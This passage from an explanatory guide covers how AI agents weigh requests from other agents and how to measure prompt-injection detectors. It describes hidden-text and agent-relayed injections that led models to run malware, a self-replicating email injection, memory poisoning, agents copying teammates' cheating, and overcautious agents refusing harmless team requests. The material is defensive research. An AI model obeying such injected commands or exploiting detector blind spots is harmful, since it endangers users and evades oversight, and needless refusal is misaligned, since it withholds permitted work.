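The manufacturer could instead require proof that a principal has delegated the authority, such as an approval signed by finance. Its agent would then reject messages from honest agents whose software is too old to produce the proof or whose keys have expired. It would also accept hostile messages from a compromised agent that has valid proof.

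To compare the three, suppose other agents send 1,000 messages requesting an action, and 10 are hostile. The error counts below are invented. Costs are in units of one false rejection, with the cost ratios taken from the $50 order, the $40,000 payment and the $5 million account change.

| Presumption | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost at ratio 4 | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost at ratio 250 |
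|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey colleagues | 10 | 0 | **40** | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Treat messages as information | 2 | 50 | 58 | **250** | 550 |
| Require proof | 1 | 160 | 164 | 260 | **410** |

Each presumption works best for a different kind of request. With these numbers, obeying colleagues is best when the cost ratio is below about 6, and requiring proof is best when it is above 110. The manufacturer should therefore choose a presumption for each kind of action rather than one for the whole agent.

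The threshold formula leads to the same conclusion, since the 1% base rate is far below the 20% threshold for the drill bits but above the 0.4% threshold for the large account change.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

An agent inherits its model developer's default for handling messages from other agents, unless its owner changes it. OpenAI publishes its default in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The May 2024 version, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already treated instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs as information rather than as commands. Another agent's message usually reaches a model in one of these two forms.

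The rule is part of what OpenAI calls the chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has a level of authority, and that the higher level takes precedence in a conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what the developers allow. The *Model Spec* (2025) identified being misled by a third party as a risk and following the chain of command as the way to address it.

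OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The spec now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. It also says that a model should not get round a restriction by delegating. For example, if the inventory agent may not change bank details, it may not ask the purchasing agent to change them.

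Two of the new examples are close to the manufacturer's problem. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model that may pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. Permission to pay the supplier therefore doesn't allow the model to assume that a new account number is genuine, however small the invoice.

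In the other example, a user asks the model to apply the new security rules posted on a company's internal wiki. The page includes an order to switch off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The model should pause and ask for confirmation, because somebody may have hacked the page. This case is harder than a stray instruction on a website because the user told the model to follow the page. OpenAI reasons that the user gave the page some authority, but probably not enough to cover these changes, and that sources inside the company can be compromised too.

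A model that is trying to be faithful to intent should still ask when an approval is missing, rather than guess. The new Model Spec warns that a model which privately decides what people really want "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The purchasing agent should therefore ask before changing the account, even if it is sure that the manufacturer would want its steel supplier paid.

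Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. An agent that Claude negotiates with on someone's behalf is not a principal, so Claude should treat its instructions as information and need not follow them. Claude should be courteous to the agent if it is courteous too, and can become suspicious if it shows ill intent.

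Under the constitution, a Claude model that directs other Claude models acts as their operator or user, so they can take orders from it, while it treats their results as information. If the purchasing agent directs the inventory agent, a message from the inventory agent that says "change the account" is only a report that somebody wants the account changed. If the inventory agent is in charge, the same message is an order from a principal, though Claude should still refuse a clearly harmful one. Whoever designs the system therefore partly determines which messages count as orders by deciding which agent directs which.

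OpenAI and Anthropic both start from the second presumption in the table, but OpenAI relies more on explicit rules and worked cases, while Anthropic wants Claude to make "holistic judgments about what to do", with only a few fixed prohibitions. An auditor can look up what an OpenAI model should do about a changed bank account. A model that reasons about why the change is suspicious might handle an unlisted trick better, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

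Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A manufacturer that relies on the default should test whether its agent follows it.

### How a signed credential works

If a request needs proof, the message has to carry evidence that the receiver can verify. A credential establishes which agent is asking and what it may do. A mandate records what a principal has authorised, for example "pay this supplier up to $40,000 before Friday".

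*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) combines the two in a design for agents that need digital signatures. A keystore is a protected device or service that holds the secret keys, so that the agent has to request each signature. The design works as follows:

1. The agent and the keystore register in advance. Each entry includes a public key, a ceiling on what the holder may do and the time of registration. An agent that has not registered cannot open a session.
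2. The keystore leaves a contact policy and a supply of single-use keys with an intermediary.
3. The agent and the keystore use one of these keys to establish a shared secret, and derive from it an encryption key for that session alone.
4. The session key encrypts a token that contains the agent's identity, its ceiling, a budget, an expiry time and the user's exact words.

An attacker who records a request cannot replay it in another session, as was possible with the older IFF codes. The design also records the user's words before the agent reads any outside material, so a hidden instruction in a file may still mislead the agent but cannot change that record.

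A record of the user's request is more helpful when the request is specific. If the accounts clerk typed "pay the steel supplier's March invoice to the account on file", a later check can detect that a payment to a new account does not match. If the clerk typed only "pay the steel supplier", the record does not show which account is right, and a misled agent could pay a thief while staying within its ceiling, budget and time limit.

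ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, instead has a person approve each purchase. According to The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet*, the user adds a card once, then reviews the goods, total and chosen card before each purchase and confirms with a face scan or fingerprint. The payment system then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date to use in place of the card's. The agent never sees the real card details, so a hostile message cannot make it reveal them.

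COINTURK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Wallet hamlesi stablecoin’le mikro ödemeleri yaygınlaştırabilir mi?* adds that the system keeps a record of every approval. The fingerprint is good evidence that the user agreed to the purchase on the screen, but it isn't evidence that the shop will deliver. Approving every purchase also takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. OpenAI is considering letting users set spending limits and categories in advance, which would make the approval work more like a standing mandate.

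### Why a compromised agent still passes

Suppose a thief has used prompt injection on the inventory agent. The agent still has its registration, its keys and its budget, so its false message about the steel supplier passes every test of identity. More evidence of the same kind does not solve this:

| Evidence with the message | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's credential | A registered agent sent it | Hostile text may have misled that agent |
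| Principal's mandate | A principal authorised this kind of action | The details may be false, such as the account number |
| User's approval of a purchase | The user agreed to what was on the screen | The seller may be dishonest |
| Hardware attestation | The agent's code is unaltered | The text that the code processed may be hostile |

The last row refers to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, calls it the most powerful tool of its kind because it protects the program even from the owner of the hardware. One system in the survey lets such environments from different manufacturers verify each other. But prompt injection does not alter the program, so a protected program can work as designed and still read a false account number and pass it on.

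A signature is still useful after something has gone wrong. Cloud Security Alliance's *From Security to Proof of AI Trust* recommends that agents sign a statement of what they are about to do and why, and says that this "will not guarantee wisdom, but it will guarantee attribution". If the steel supplier's agent signed the false account number, the manufacturer can use the signature as evidence in a dispute over who bears the loss. Knowing this may also encourage the supplier to protect its agent better.

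Suppose 1% of all messages are hostile, with a tenth of those coming from compromised agents and the rest from outsiders. Suppose also that 99% of honest messages carry a valid credential and that outsiders succeed in forging one once in 1,000 attempts. A compromised agent uses its own keys, so its messages carry a valid credential as often as honest ones do. A message with a valid credential then has roughly a 0.1% chance of being hostile, which is below even the 0.4% threshold for the $5 million account change.

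Now suppose attackers notice that forgery rarely works and start breaking into agents instead, until half of the hostile messages come from compromised agents. A message with a valid credential is then about 0.5% likely to be hostile, even though signatures are as hard to forge as before, and the agent should no longer change the account based on it. A company that relies on credentials therefore needs to track how its attackers get in as well as how many there are.

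Models may also treat a credential as proof of more than it establishes. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an authenticated approval made models more willing to act on both true and false claims. A designer can reduce this risk by having separate software verify the credential and enforce its limits, and by telling the model only which facts the credential establishes.

### How models have treated requests from peers

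*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), now mainly of historical interest, tested whether 18 models would install malware on a test computer, and compared requests from other agents with requests by other routes. In the first test, the researchers put the command directly in the model's prompt. In the second, they hid it as white text on a white background in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to another agent, which had the tools to run it.

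| Route of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Planted document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the planted document, and Llama 4 also resisted the direct request, but all three ran the command when another agent sent it. In the planted-document and peer-agent tests, users still received a correct answer to their original question whenever the malware ran, so they had no reason to suspect an attack. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

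A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once in up to 18 attempts (six prompts with at most three runs each). A model that runs it only 10% of the time has an 85% chance of doing so at least once in 18 independent attempts. The 100% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models always obeyed their peers. The difference between the routes comes from three models.

The design of the third test also encouraged obedience. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the calling agent sent and return the output, so the researchers had in effect chosen the first presumption for it. The calling agent also passed on the command without the persuasive text that surrounded it in the other tests. That text may help to trick a model, but it may also reveal the attack. The three models may have obeyed because they trusted another agent, because they were following their assigned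 role, or because they had fewer signs of an attack, and each explanation would call for a different fix.

In the direct test, five models recognised the command as malicious and ran it anyway. The researchers attribute this to the urgent wording and to the models having a tool that could do the job. A better classifier would not have helped, because the models had already detected the attack. Refusal has to follow automatically when the score crosses the threshold, preferably in software outside the model.

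Newer models may behave differently, and probably differ from one another. When Vaid tested whether agents copied their teammates' cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 never did, while GPT-5.6 Luna usually did. The test covered cheating rather than malware, but the gap between the models is a good reason to test the particular model an agent will use.

Instructions that travel from agent to agent remain a concern in 2026. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* describes an OpenAI report on a prompt injection that can copy itself, much like a computer worm. In OpenAI's scenario, an email contains hidden instructions for any AI agent that processes it, including what to put in the reply. OpenAI has seen no effects outside its simulated training and evaluation environments.

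When the inventory agent summarises an email, an outsider's instruction can reach the purchasing agent in a message from a colleague. If the purchasing agent presumes that colleagues are honest, it extends that presumption to the outsider. It should instead trust the request only as much as it trusts the least trusted source behind it, which here is the email.

To do that, the receiving agent has to know about the email. The inventory agent could mention it, but an agent that has been misled may leave it out. It is safer for the software that connects the agents to record automatically what each one read before writing a message. The drawback is that an agent that read one stranger's email in the morning would count as a doubtful source for the rest of the day, unless the software can work out which of the agent's messages the email could have affected.

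### The case for trusting colleagues

A company divides work among agents so that each can rely on what the others have done. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent recounts the stock whenever the inventory agent reports a shortage, it repeats work that has already been done. Safety instructions can also make agents too cautious to work together well. In experiments by Peigné and colleagues, agents with passive safety instructions refused almost half of the unusual but harmless requests from their own team.

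Asking people to confirm every request is also expensive, as it was with phone calls to suppliers. If one internal request in 10,000 is hostile and each confirmation takes $2 of an employee's time, stopping one attack costs at least $20,000. That is worth paying to prevent a $40,000 theft, but not to prevent a fraudulent order of drill bits.

Outside the company, treating unknown agents as hostile shuts out honest customers. OpenAI acknowledges that websites and fraud filters can wrongly block purchases by agents, according to The Insider. It has published guidance for merchants and is working with the payment companies Stripe, Adyen and Checkout.com to reduce the problem. A shop that blocks every automated buyer avoids some fraud but loses sales to shops that can tell honest agents from fraudulent ones.

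The argument for cooperation is strongest for reports, because an agent can rely on what another agent reports without following its instructions. The purchasing agent can believe that drill bits are running low and order the usual quantity from the usual supplier, because its principal has already authorised that order. If the report is false, the manufacturer has a spare box of drill bits. Trusting a report of a new bank account in the same way would be reckless, because a single false one can lead the agent to send $40,000 to a thief.

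A cooperative default also lets agents build a record, which can later justify more trust or less. An agent that refuses every request from a new colleague learns very little about whether that colleague is reliable. Granting small, reversible requests lets it find out with little risk. The purchasing agent should still remember that a thief can also behave well for a month before asking for the account change.

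## Measuring how well a check separates honest from hostile inputs

A check can give the purchasing agent more information than its owner's defaults do, but the owner has to know how good the check is. Vendors usually report one or two percentages, which can be accurate and still mislead the owner about how the check will perform in use.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 inputs, 10 of them hostile. A check catches 90% of the hostile inputs and wrongly refuses 1% of the honest ones. It stops 9 hostile inputs and refuses about 100 honest ones, so only about 8% of its refusals are correct.

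Whether the check is worth having depends on the cost ratio. Here are the totals, in units of one false rejection:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 10 | 1 |
| False rejections | 0 | 100 |
| **Total cost at ratio 100** | 1,000 | **200** |
| **Total cost at ratio 10** | **100** | 110 |

The check removes four-fifths of the loss at a ratio of 100, but at a ratio of 10 it causes more loss than it prevents, and the agent would do better to accept every input.

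To find the break-even point, let R be the cost ratio. Without the check, the ten attacks cost 10R. With it, one attack and 100 false rejections cost R + 100. The two are equal when 9R = 100, so the check pays for itself only if R is above about 11. That is also the number of honest inputs the agent refuses for each hostile one it catches. In general,

break-even ratio = (false rejection rate × share of honest inputs) / (catch rate × base rate)

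where the catch rate is the share of hostile inputs that the check refuses. The manufacturer should use this check for $40,000 payments, where the ratio is 100, but not to refuse $50 orders of drill bits, where it is 4. If attacks became ten times as common, the break-even ratio would fall to about 1.1 and the check would be worth using for both. (A flag that is too weak to justify a refusal may still justify a cheap review.)

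Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In Axelsson's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and two break-ins leave traces in 20 of them. Even if the software flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged only one record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, 98% would be. (Patriot crews had a similar problem, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.)

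Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor, because staff who see mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore every alarm. That argument concerns whether people believe alarms, and reducing false alarms is not always the change that saves the most. In the example above, at a ratio of 100, catching the tenth attack would save 100 units, while halving the false rejections would save only 50. At a ratio of 10, halving the false rejections would save five times as much as catching the tenth attack.

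Tests of detectors for AI agents rarely use low base rates of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's tool-call record. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen hijacked session had an 88% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest one. With attacks in 2% of sessions, the detector raised 12 false alerts for every true one. If half of the sessions had been attacks, it would have raised about four true alerts for every false one at the same threshold.

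### Testing on the agent's own traffic

A manufacturer can avoid this problem by measuring the false rejection rate and the catch rate separately. It can measure the false rejection rate by running the check on a month of ordinary supplier messages, after someone has removed any hostile ones. It can then plant attacks in copies of those messages and run the check again to measure the catch rate. The manufacturer can then put both rates and its own base rate into the formula.

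A check's false-alarm rate has to be measured on ordinary honest inputs. The detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) looks for false facts that attackers have planted in an agent's memory. Its developers originally measured false alarms on sessions in which another defence had stopped an attack. When they tested it on 4,360 sessions with only harmless facts, such as meeting times and project deadlines, it wrongly flagged about 39% of the sessions.

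Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes a careful way to build both samples. Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks that include the correct tool calls for simulated tasks such as paying bills or helping an airline's customers. Liu ran those calls without a model and recorded what the tools returned, so these outputs were certain to be honest. Liu then planted attack text in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that changed as hostile. A company could do the same with a test copy of its ordering system.

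The results are most useful when expressed as blocked work. PIGuard, a free detector, flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's honest outputs at its default threshold. Because most tasks involve several outputs, it would have blocked 59.8% of tasks. In one blocked task, the user asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill, and the detector gave the tool's reply, "Password updated.", the highest possible suspicion score.

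To compare detectors, a tester should set each one to the same low false rejection rate, such as 1%, and report how many attacks it catches at that rate. Otherwise, a detector that rejects almost everything will look excellent. The tester should also choose the threshold on one set of honest inputs and test it on another. Liu set the 1% threshold on the same outputs used in the test and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

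### How many samples are enough

A check that accepts all 100 honest inputs in a test could still have a false rejection rate of 3%, because a check with that rate would accept all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, no rejections in n honest inputs gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 honest inputs with no rejections to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

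The difference can determine whether the check is worth using. If the check in the base-rate example wrongly refused 3% of honest inputs instead of 1%, its break-even ratio would rise from 11 to 33.

A threshold set on a small sample can miss its target error rate on new inputs. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines a model's internal activity for signs that a request breaks the agent's rules. Wang and colleagues used 100 honest queries to set its threshold so that it would refuse at most 1% of them. When they tested it on other honest queries, it refused between 0.34% and 3.67%, depending on the agent and the model. Such a spread is to be expected, because one error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%. The difference was visible only because they measured the rate on new queries.

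The same arithmetic applies to the catch rate, but hostile samples are harder to get. If one input in 1,000 is hostile, a company has to wait for 100,000 inputs to see 100 real attacks, so it needs to plant test attacks as well. The planted attacks should differ from each other. Three hundred copies of one fraudulent email with different supplier names provide little more information than a single copy, since a check that misses one will probably miss them all.

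### How detectors did when researchers retested them

Buyers who cannot run their own tests rely on published scores, and several studies from 2026 show how poorly those carry over from one kind of input to another. Liu tested fifteen detectors on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. These are the results for four of them:

| Detector | Attacks caught on BIPIA | On AgentDojo | On τ-bench | Honest AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default threshold |
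|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

All the catch rates are measured at the threshold where a detector rejects 1% of honest inputs. Someone who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which misses almost every attack in AgentDojo.

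Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not on the attacks in Liu's test. They had also trained it on most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. It caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs' developers trained their detector on attacks planted in documents and tool results, and Liu found no overlap between that training data and any of the three benchmarks. A buyer should therefore ask what kind of text a detector was trained on, as well as how it scored.

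False rejection rates were more consistent. A detector that often flagged honest outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. Some of these errors are easy to fix. When Liu identified the input to one detector, Sheltron, as a tool result instead of leaving the source unspecified, its false rejection rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors on the same 694 prompts and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. Two of the detectors used the language models DeBERTa and RoBERTa. The unfamiliar data here are harmful requests and ordinary instructions from sources that neither detector had seen:

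| False rejection rate | DeBERTa, familiar | DeBERTa, unfamiliar | RoBERTa, familiar | RoBERTa, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 34% | 55% | 44% |
| 5% | 94% | 52% | 96% | 58% |
| 10% | 97% | 59% | 98% | 63% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, DeBERTa catches more of the familiar attacks and RoBERTa catches more of the unfamiliar ones. But the familiar test had only 40 honest prompts, so wrongly flagging just one gives a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and the first-row figures for that test are therefore catch rates with no false positives. The first-row figures for the unfamiliar test are more reliable because it had 384 honest prompts.

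In another test, the honest prompts contained words that are typical of attacks. A simple model that counts words and phrases did best overall. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf product, caught no attacks at a threshold that rejected 1% of honest prompts, and only 0.3% of attacks at one that rejected 5%. On a more conventional set of attacks, LLM Guard was among the best.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked at honest prompts about security, such as a question about how an attack works. One detector blocked about a third of these prompts, even though it scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Training on invented examples of suspicious-looking honest prompts almost eliminated these false alarms for similar invented prompts, but helped much less with real ones from public collections. They also trained the same detector five times,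 and the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a threshold from one version of a detector may be useless for the next.

### When to move the threshold and when to replace the check

A poor result on new data can mean that the threshold is in the wrong place or that the check cannot tell honest inputs from hostile ones. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports both problems. Biswas set each detector's threshold to refuse 1% of honest standalone prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, refused 40% of honest emails and tables and missed 69% of attacks that told the model to change its behaviour, for example by answering in code.

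Resetting ProtectAI-v2's threshold to refuse only 1% of those documents made it miss 99% of the same attacks. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.42, worse than random guessing, so no threshold could have made it useful for these documents.

Biswas also used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge the same documents. It missed 80% of the attacks, compared with 69% for ProtectAI-v2. But it wrongly refused only 0.1% of honest documents, and its area under the curve was 0.91. Its threshold was too high for this kind of text, and lowering it would catch many more attacks with a modest increase in false rejections.

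### Why a score of 0.9 may not mean 90%

The threshold formula works only if scores are calibrated, meaning that inputs with a score of 0.9 are hostile 90% of the time. To check this, a company can sort past inputs into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of its inputs that were hostile. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, with more weight on bands that contain more inputs.

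Akinrele and Gowda cite research showing that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, like the naive Bayesian classifiers that Elkan described, and that temperature scaling can correct much of this. Temperature scaling pulls every score towards the middle by an amount chosen using test data. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot improve the ROC curve.

The base rate can make an even bigger difference. If half of the training inputs were hostile, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an input from that mixture is hostile. For an agent that receives one hostile input in 1,000, Elkan's correction changes those odds to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. If the agent's cost ratio is 100, it should accept the input, because that probability is just below its threshold of 1/101, or about 0.99%.

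When attacks are rare, a detector can have a low calibration error even if it gives most attacks scores close to zero. Biswas measured an error of 0.062 for Prompt Guard 2 on 838 documents, only 60 of which contained an attack in the form of planted scams or misinformation. A detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had an error of about 0.072. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907, because it scored most of them near zero.

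Biswas found that the attacks each detector missed had average scores below 0.01, and describes such misses as near-certain. The low scores are partly a result of the test's design, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and any attack scoring above the detector's threshold counted as caught. A very low score for an attack also doesn't prove bad calibration. If 1,000 inputs each score 0.1% and one of them is hostile, the scores are perfectly calibrated, even though the hostile input was rated almost certainly honest. Still, an agent that sends only inputs with middling scores to review would never send these attacks.

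### What wrong refusals cost in lost work

A false rejection rate doesn't show how much work a check prevents. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites an early measurement from AgentDojo, where adding a detector cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed with no attack present from 69.0% to 41.5%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much work a detector can prevent. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, a detector like this would leave about 2,750 more of every 10,000 tasks unfinished to stop at most 10 attacks. Using it makes sense only if an attack is at least 275 times as bad as an unfinished task.

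Bhowmik measured the side effects on harmless inputs of four newer defences, which protect an agent's long-term memory from false facts. The agent stored facts from five long, harmless conversations and then answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each defence three times.

| Defence | What it wrongly blocked | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for known attack phrases | 0 of 2,250 messages | 0% |
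| Check on where a message came from | 0 of 2,250 messages | 0% |
| Model that screens each message before storage | 9 of 2,250 messages (0.4%) | 1.5% |
| Model that screens each memory before use | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | 3.0% |

No defence measurably reduced the share of correct answers, although a test of this size could easily miss a loss of one or two percentage points. The second row means little because the conversations contained no information about origin, so the check had nothing to flag.

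The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, so the model that screened them had ten chances to withhold one, and it withheld at least one on 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the withheld memories, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. They found a good reason to withhold only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them made a correct answer wrong in only three cases. The agent usually had enough other memories to answer. A purchasing agent would have no such backup if the check withheld its only record of a phone call confirming a new bank account.

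In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik reported that this defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions when the defence was on. A company that compares its agent with and without a check should therefore keep everything else the same.

### Measuring a check that is already in use

Once an agent is in use, its false acceptances are easier to detect than its false refusals. If it pays a thief, the real supplier will eventually ask for the money, but an honest supplier that it refuses may give up, leaving the same log as a thief who gave up. The manufacturer can therefore count many of the false acceptances, after some delay, but must investigate the refusals to learn how many were wrong.

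Reviewing a random sample of refused requests can show roughly how many were hostile. At its 2% threshold, the purchasing agent refuses 1,070 of 10,000 requests. Phoning the suppliers behind 100 of these would cost $20,000 at $200 a call, and about seven of the requests should turn out to be hostile. The sample has to be random because suppliers who complain are not typical of those who were refused, and thieves sometimes complain too.

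For small requests, the agent can learn more cheaply by letting a few through. It could place one in 50 of the $50 orders it would normally refuse, chosen at random, and have someone check whether the drill bits arrive. The manufacturer should never do this with a $5 million account change, because a single fraudulent change would cost more than the information is worth.

Reviewers should not know what the check decided, since people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. Mixing some accepted requests into the sample hides the verdict and helps find attacks that nobody has noticed. But only 20 of the 8,930 accepted requests are hostile, so 100 random calls would probably find none. It is better to sample accepted requests with scores near the threshold more heavily and correct for this when estimating the total. The manufacturer should also regularly send harmless test attacks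 through the live system, because real attackers change their methods.

A high share of wrong refusals doesn't by itself mean that the threshold is too low. What matters is the share of hostile inputs just at the threshold, which should be about one in 101 at a cost ratio of 100. It takes several hundred reviews to measure such a small share, so the manufacturer may have to collect them over many months and watch for rougher signs in the meantime:

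| Where to look | Threshold too low: the agent refuses too much | Threshold too high: the agent accepts too much |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed inputs with scores near the threshold | Fewer than 1 in 101 are hostile | More than 1 in 101 are hostile |
| Accepted inputs that later proved hostile | Far fewer than their scores predicted | Far more than their scores predicted |
| Test attacks | The agent stops nearly all of them, along with much ordinary work | Many get through |
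| Suppliers | They phone instead of sending messages, or stop offering stock | They report payments that never arrived |
| Staff | They approve held requests without reading them, or buy things themselves | They hear about fraud from the bank before the agent has flagged anything |

Some of these signs have other causes. Payments can go missing because the bank made a mistake, and scores can predict too few thefts because they are badly calibrated. If an agent shows clear signs from both columns, moving the threshold will not be enough, and its owner should look for a better check.

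## Combining checks and passing doubtful cases to a reviewer

An owner who cannot find a better check can sometimes combine two ordinary ones instead. Suppose the manufacturer has two classifiers for bank-account requests, one based on the wording and one based on the supplier's payment history. Each accepts 20% of hostile requests and refuses 10% of honest ones, the same rates as the purchasing agent's original classifier at its 2% threshold.

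The agent could accept a request only when both checks pass it. If the checks err independently, 20% × 20% = 4% of hostile requests get through, but only 90% × 90% = 81% of honest ones do, so the false rejection rate rises to 19%. If the agent instead accepts a request when either check passes it, only 1% of honest requests are rejected, but 36% of hostile ones get through.

A third check of the same quality would allow a majority vote, which reduces both errors. The costs below are for 10,000 requests, 100 of them hostile, in units of one false rejection:

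| The agent accepts if | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only check passes the request | 20% | 10% | 2,990 | 1,190 |
| Both checks pass it | 4% | 19% | 2,281 | 1,921 |
| Either check passes it | 36% | 1% | 3,699 | 459 |
| Two of three checks pass it | 10.4% | 2.8% | **1,317** | **381** |

Requiring an input to pass both checks costs less when the cost ratio is above about 56, and accepting it if it passes either check costs less below that. The manufacturer could therefore use the same two checks for $40,000 payments and $50 orders, requiring both for the payments and either one for the orders.

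Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the same formulas for medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. They assume, as the table does, that the tests err independently, but acknowledge that real tests may not.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Two classifiers trained on similar data will often miss the same attacks, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both fail. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, corrects for this by adding a covariance, which measures how far the two tests' errors coincide. For two checks that each miss 20% of attacks, the covariance is the correlation × 20% × 80%. At a correlation of 0.5, 4% + 8% = 12% of attacks get past both checks, three times as many as if the checks were independent.

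Here is what happens to the rule that both checks must pass a request:

| Correlation between the checks' errors | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Saving over one check at ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% | $284,000 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% | $142,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | $0 |

The false rejection rate falls as the correlation rises, because the second check refuses fewer of the honest requests that the first accepted. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that correlation has opposite effects on the two errors. Under this rule, the manufacturer wants checks that miss different attacks but wrongly flag the same honest suppliers. A pair that did both perfectly would accept no hostile requests and refuse only 10% of honest ones.

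Correlated errors also undermine majority votes. Some developers ask several language models to judge the same text, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven.

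Kohli measures the loss with a formula:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. Better models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. None of this work measured attacks on a purchasing agent.

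A second check is therefore most useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. A call to the supplier can expose a thief's message however well it is written, but only if the phone number on file is really the supplier's. The agent should therefore not let the same message change both the phone number and the bank account.

### Two errors that are both intolerable

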